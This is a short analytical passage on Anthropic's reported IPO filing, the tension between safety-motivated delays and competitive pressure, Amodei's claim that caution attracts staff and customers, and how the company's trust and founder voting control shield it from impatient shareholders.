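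Anthropic admitted in its S-1 that delaying or withholding models for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. In October, he concluded that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its own training.

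Amodei thinks caution also brings commercial benefits. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If careful developers attract better staff or more customers, the growth gap shrinks and could even reverse. His evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from this reputation, and he accepts that competition also pushes developers towards carelessness.

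Anthropic's unusual ownership gives it some protection from impatient shareholders. The law requires it to balance their financial interests against its public purpose. A trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and after the share sale the founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who want faster growth can sell their shares, but they can't easily replace the people in charge. This gives the company room to be cautious, though the founders could still decide that keeping up with rivals matters more.
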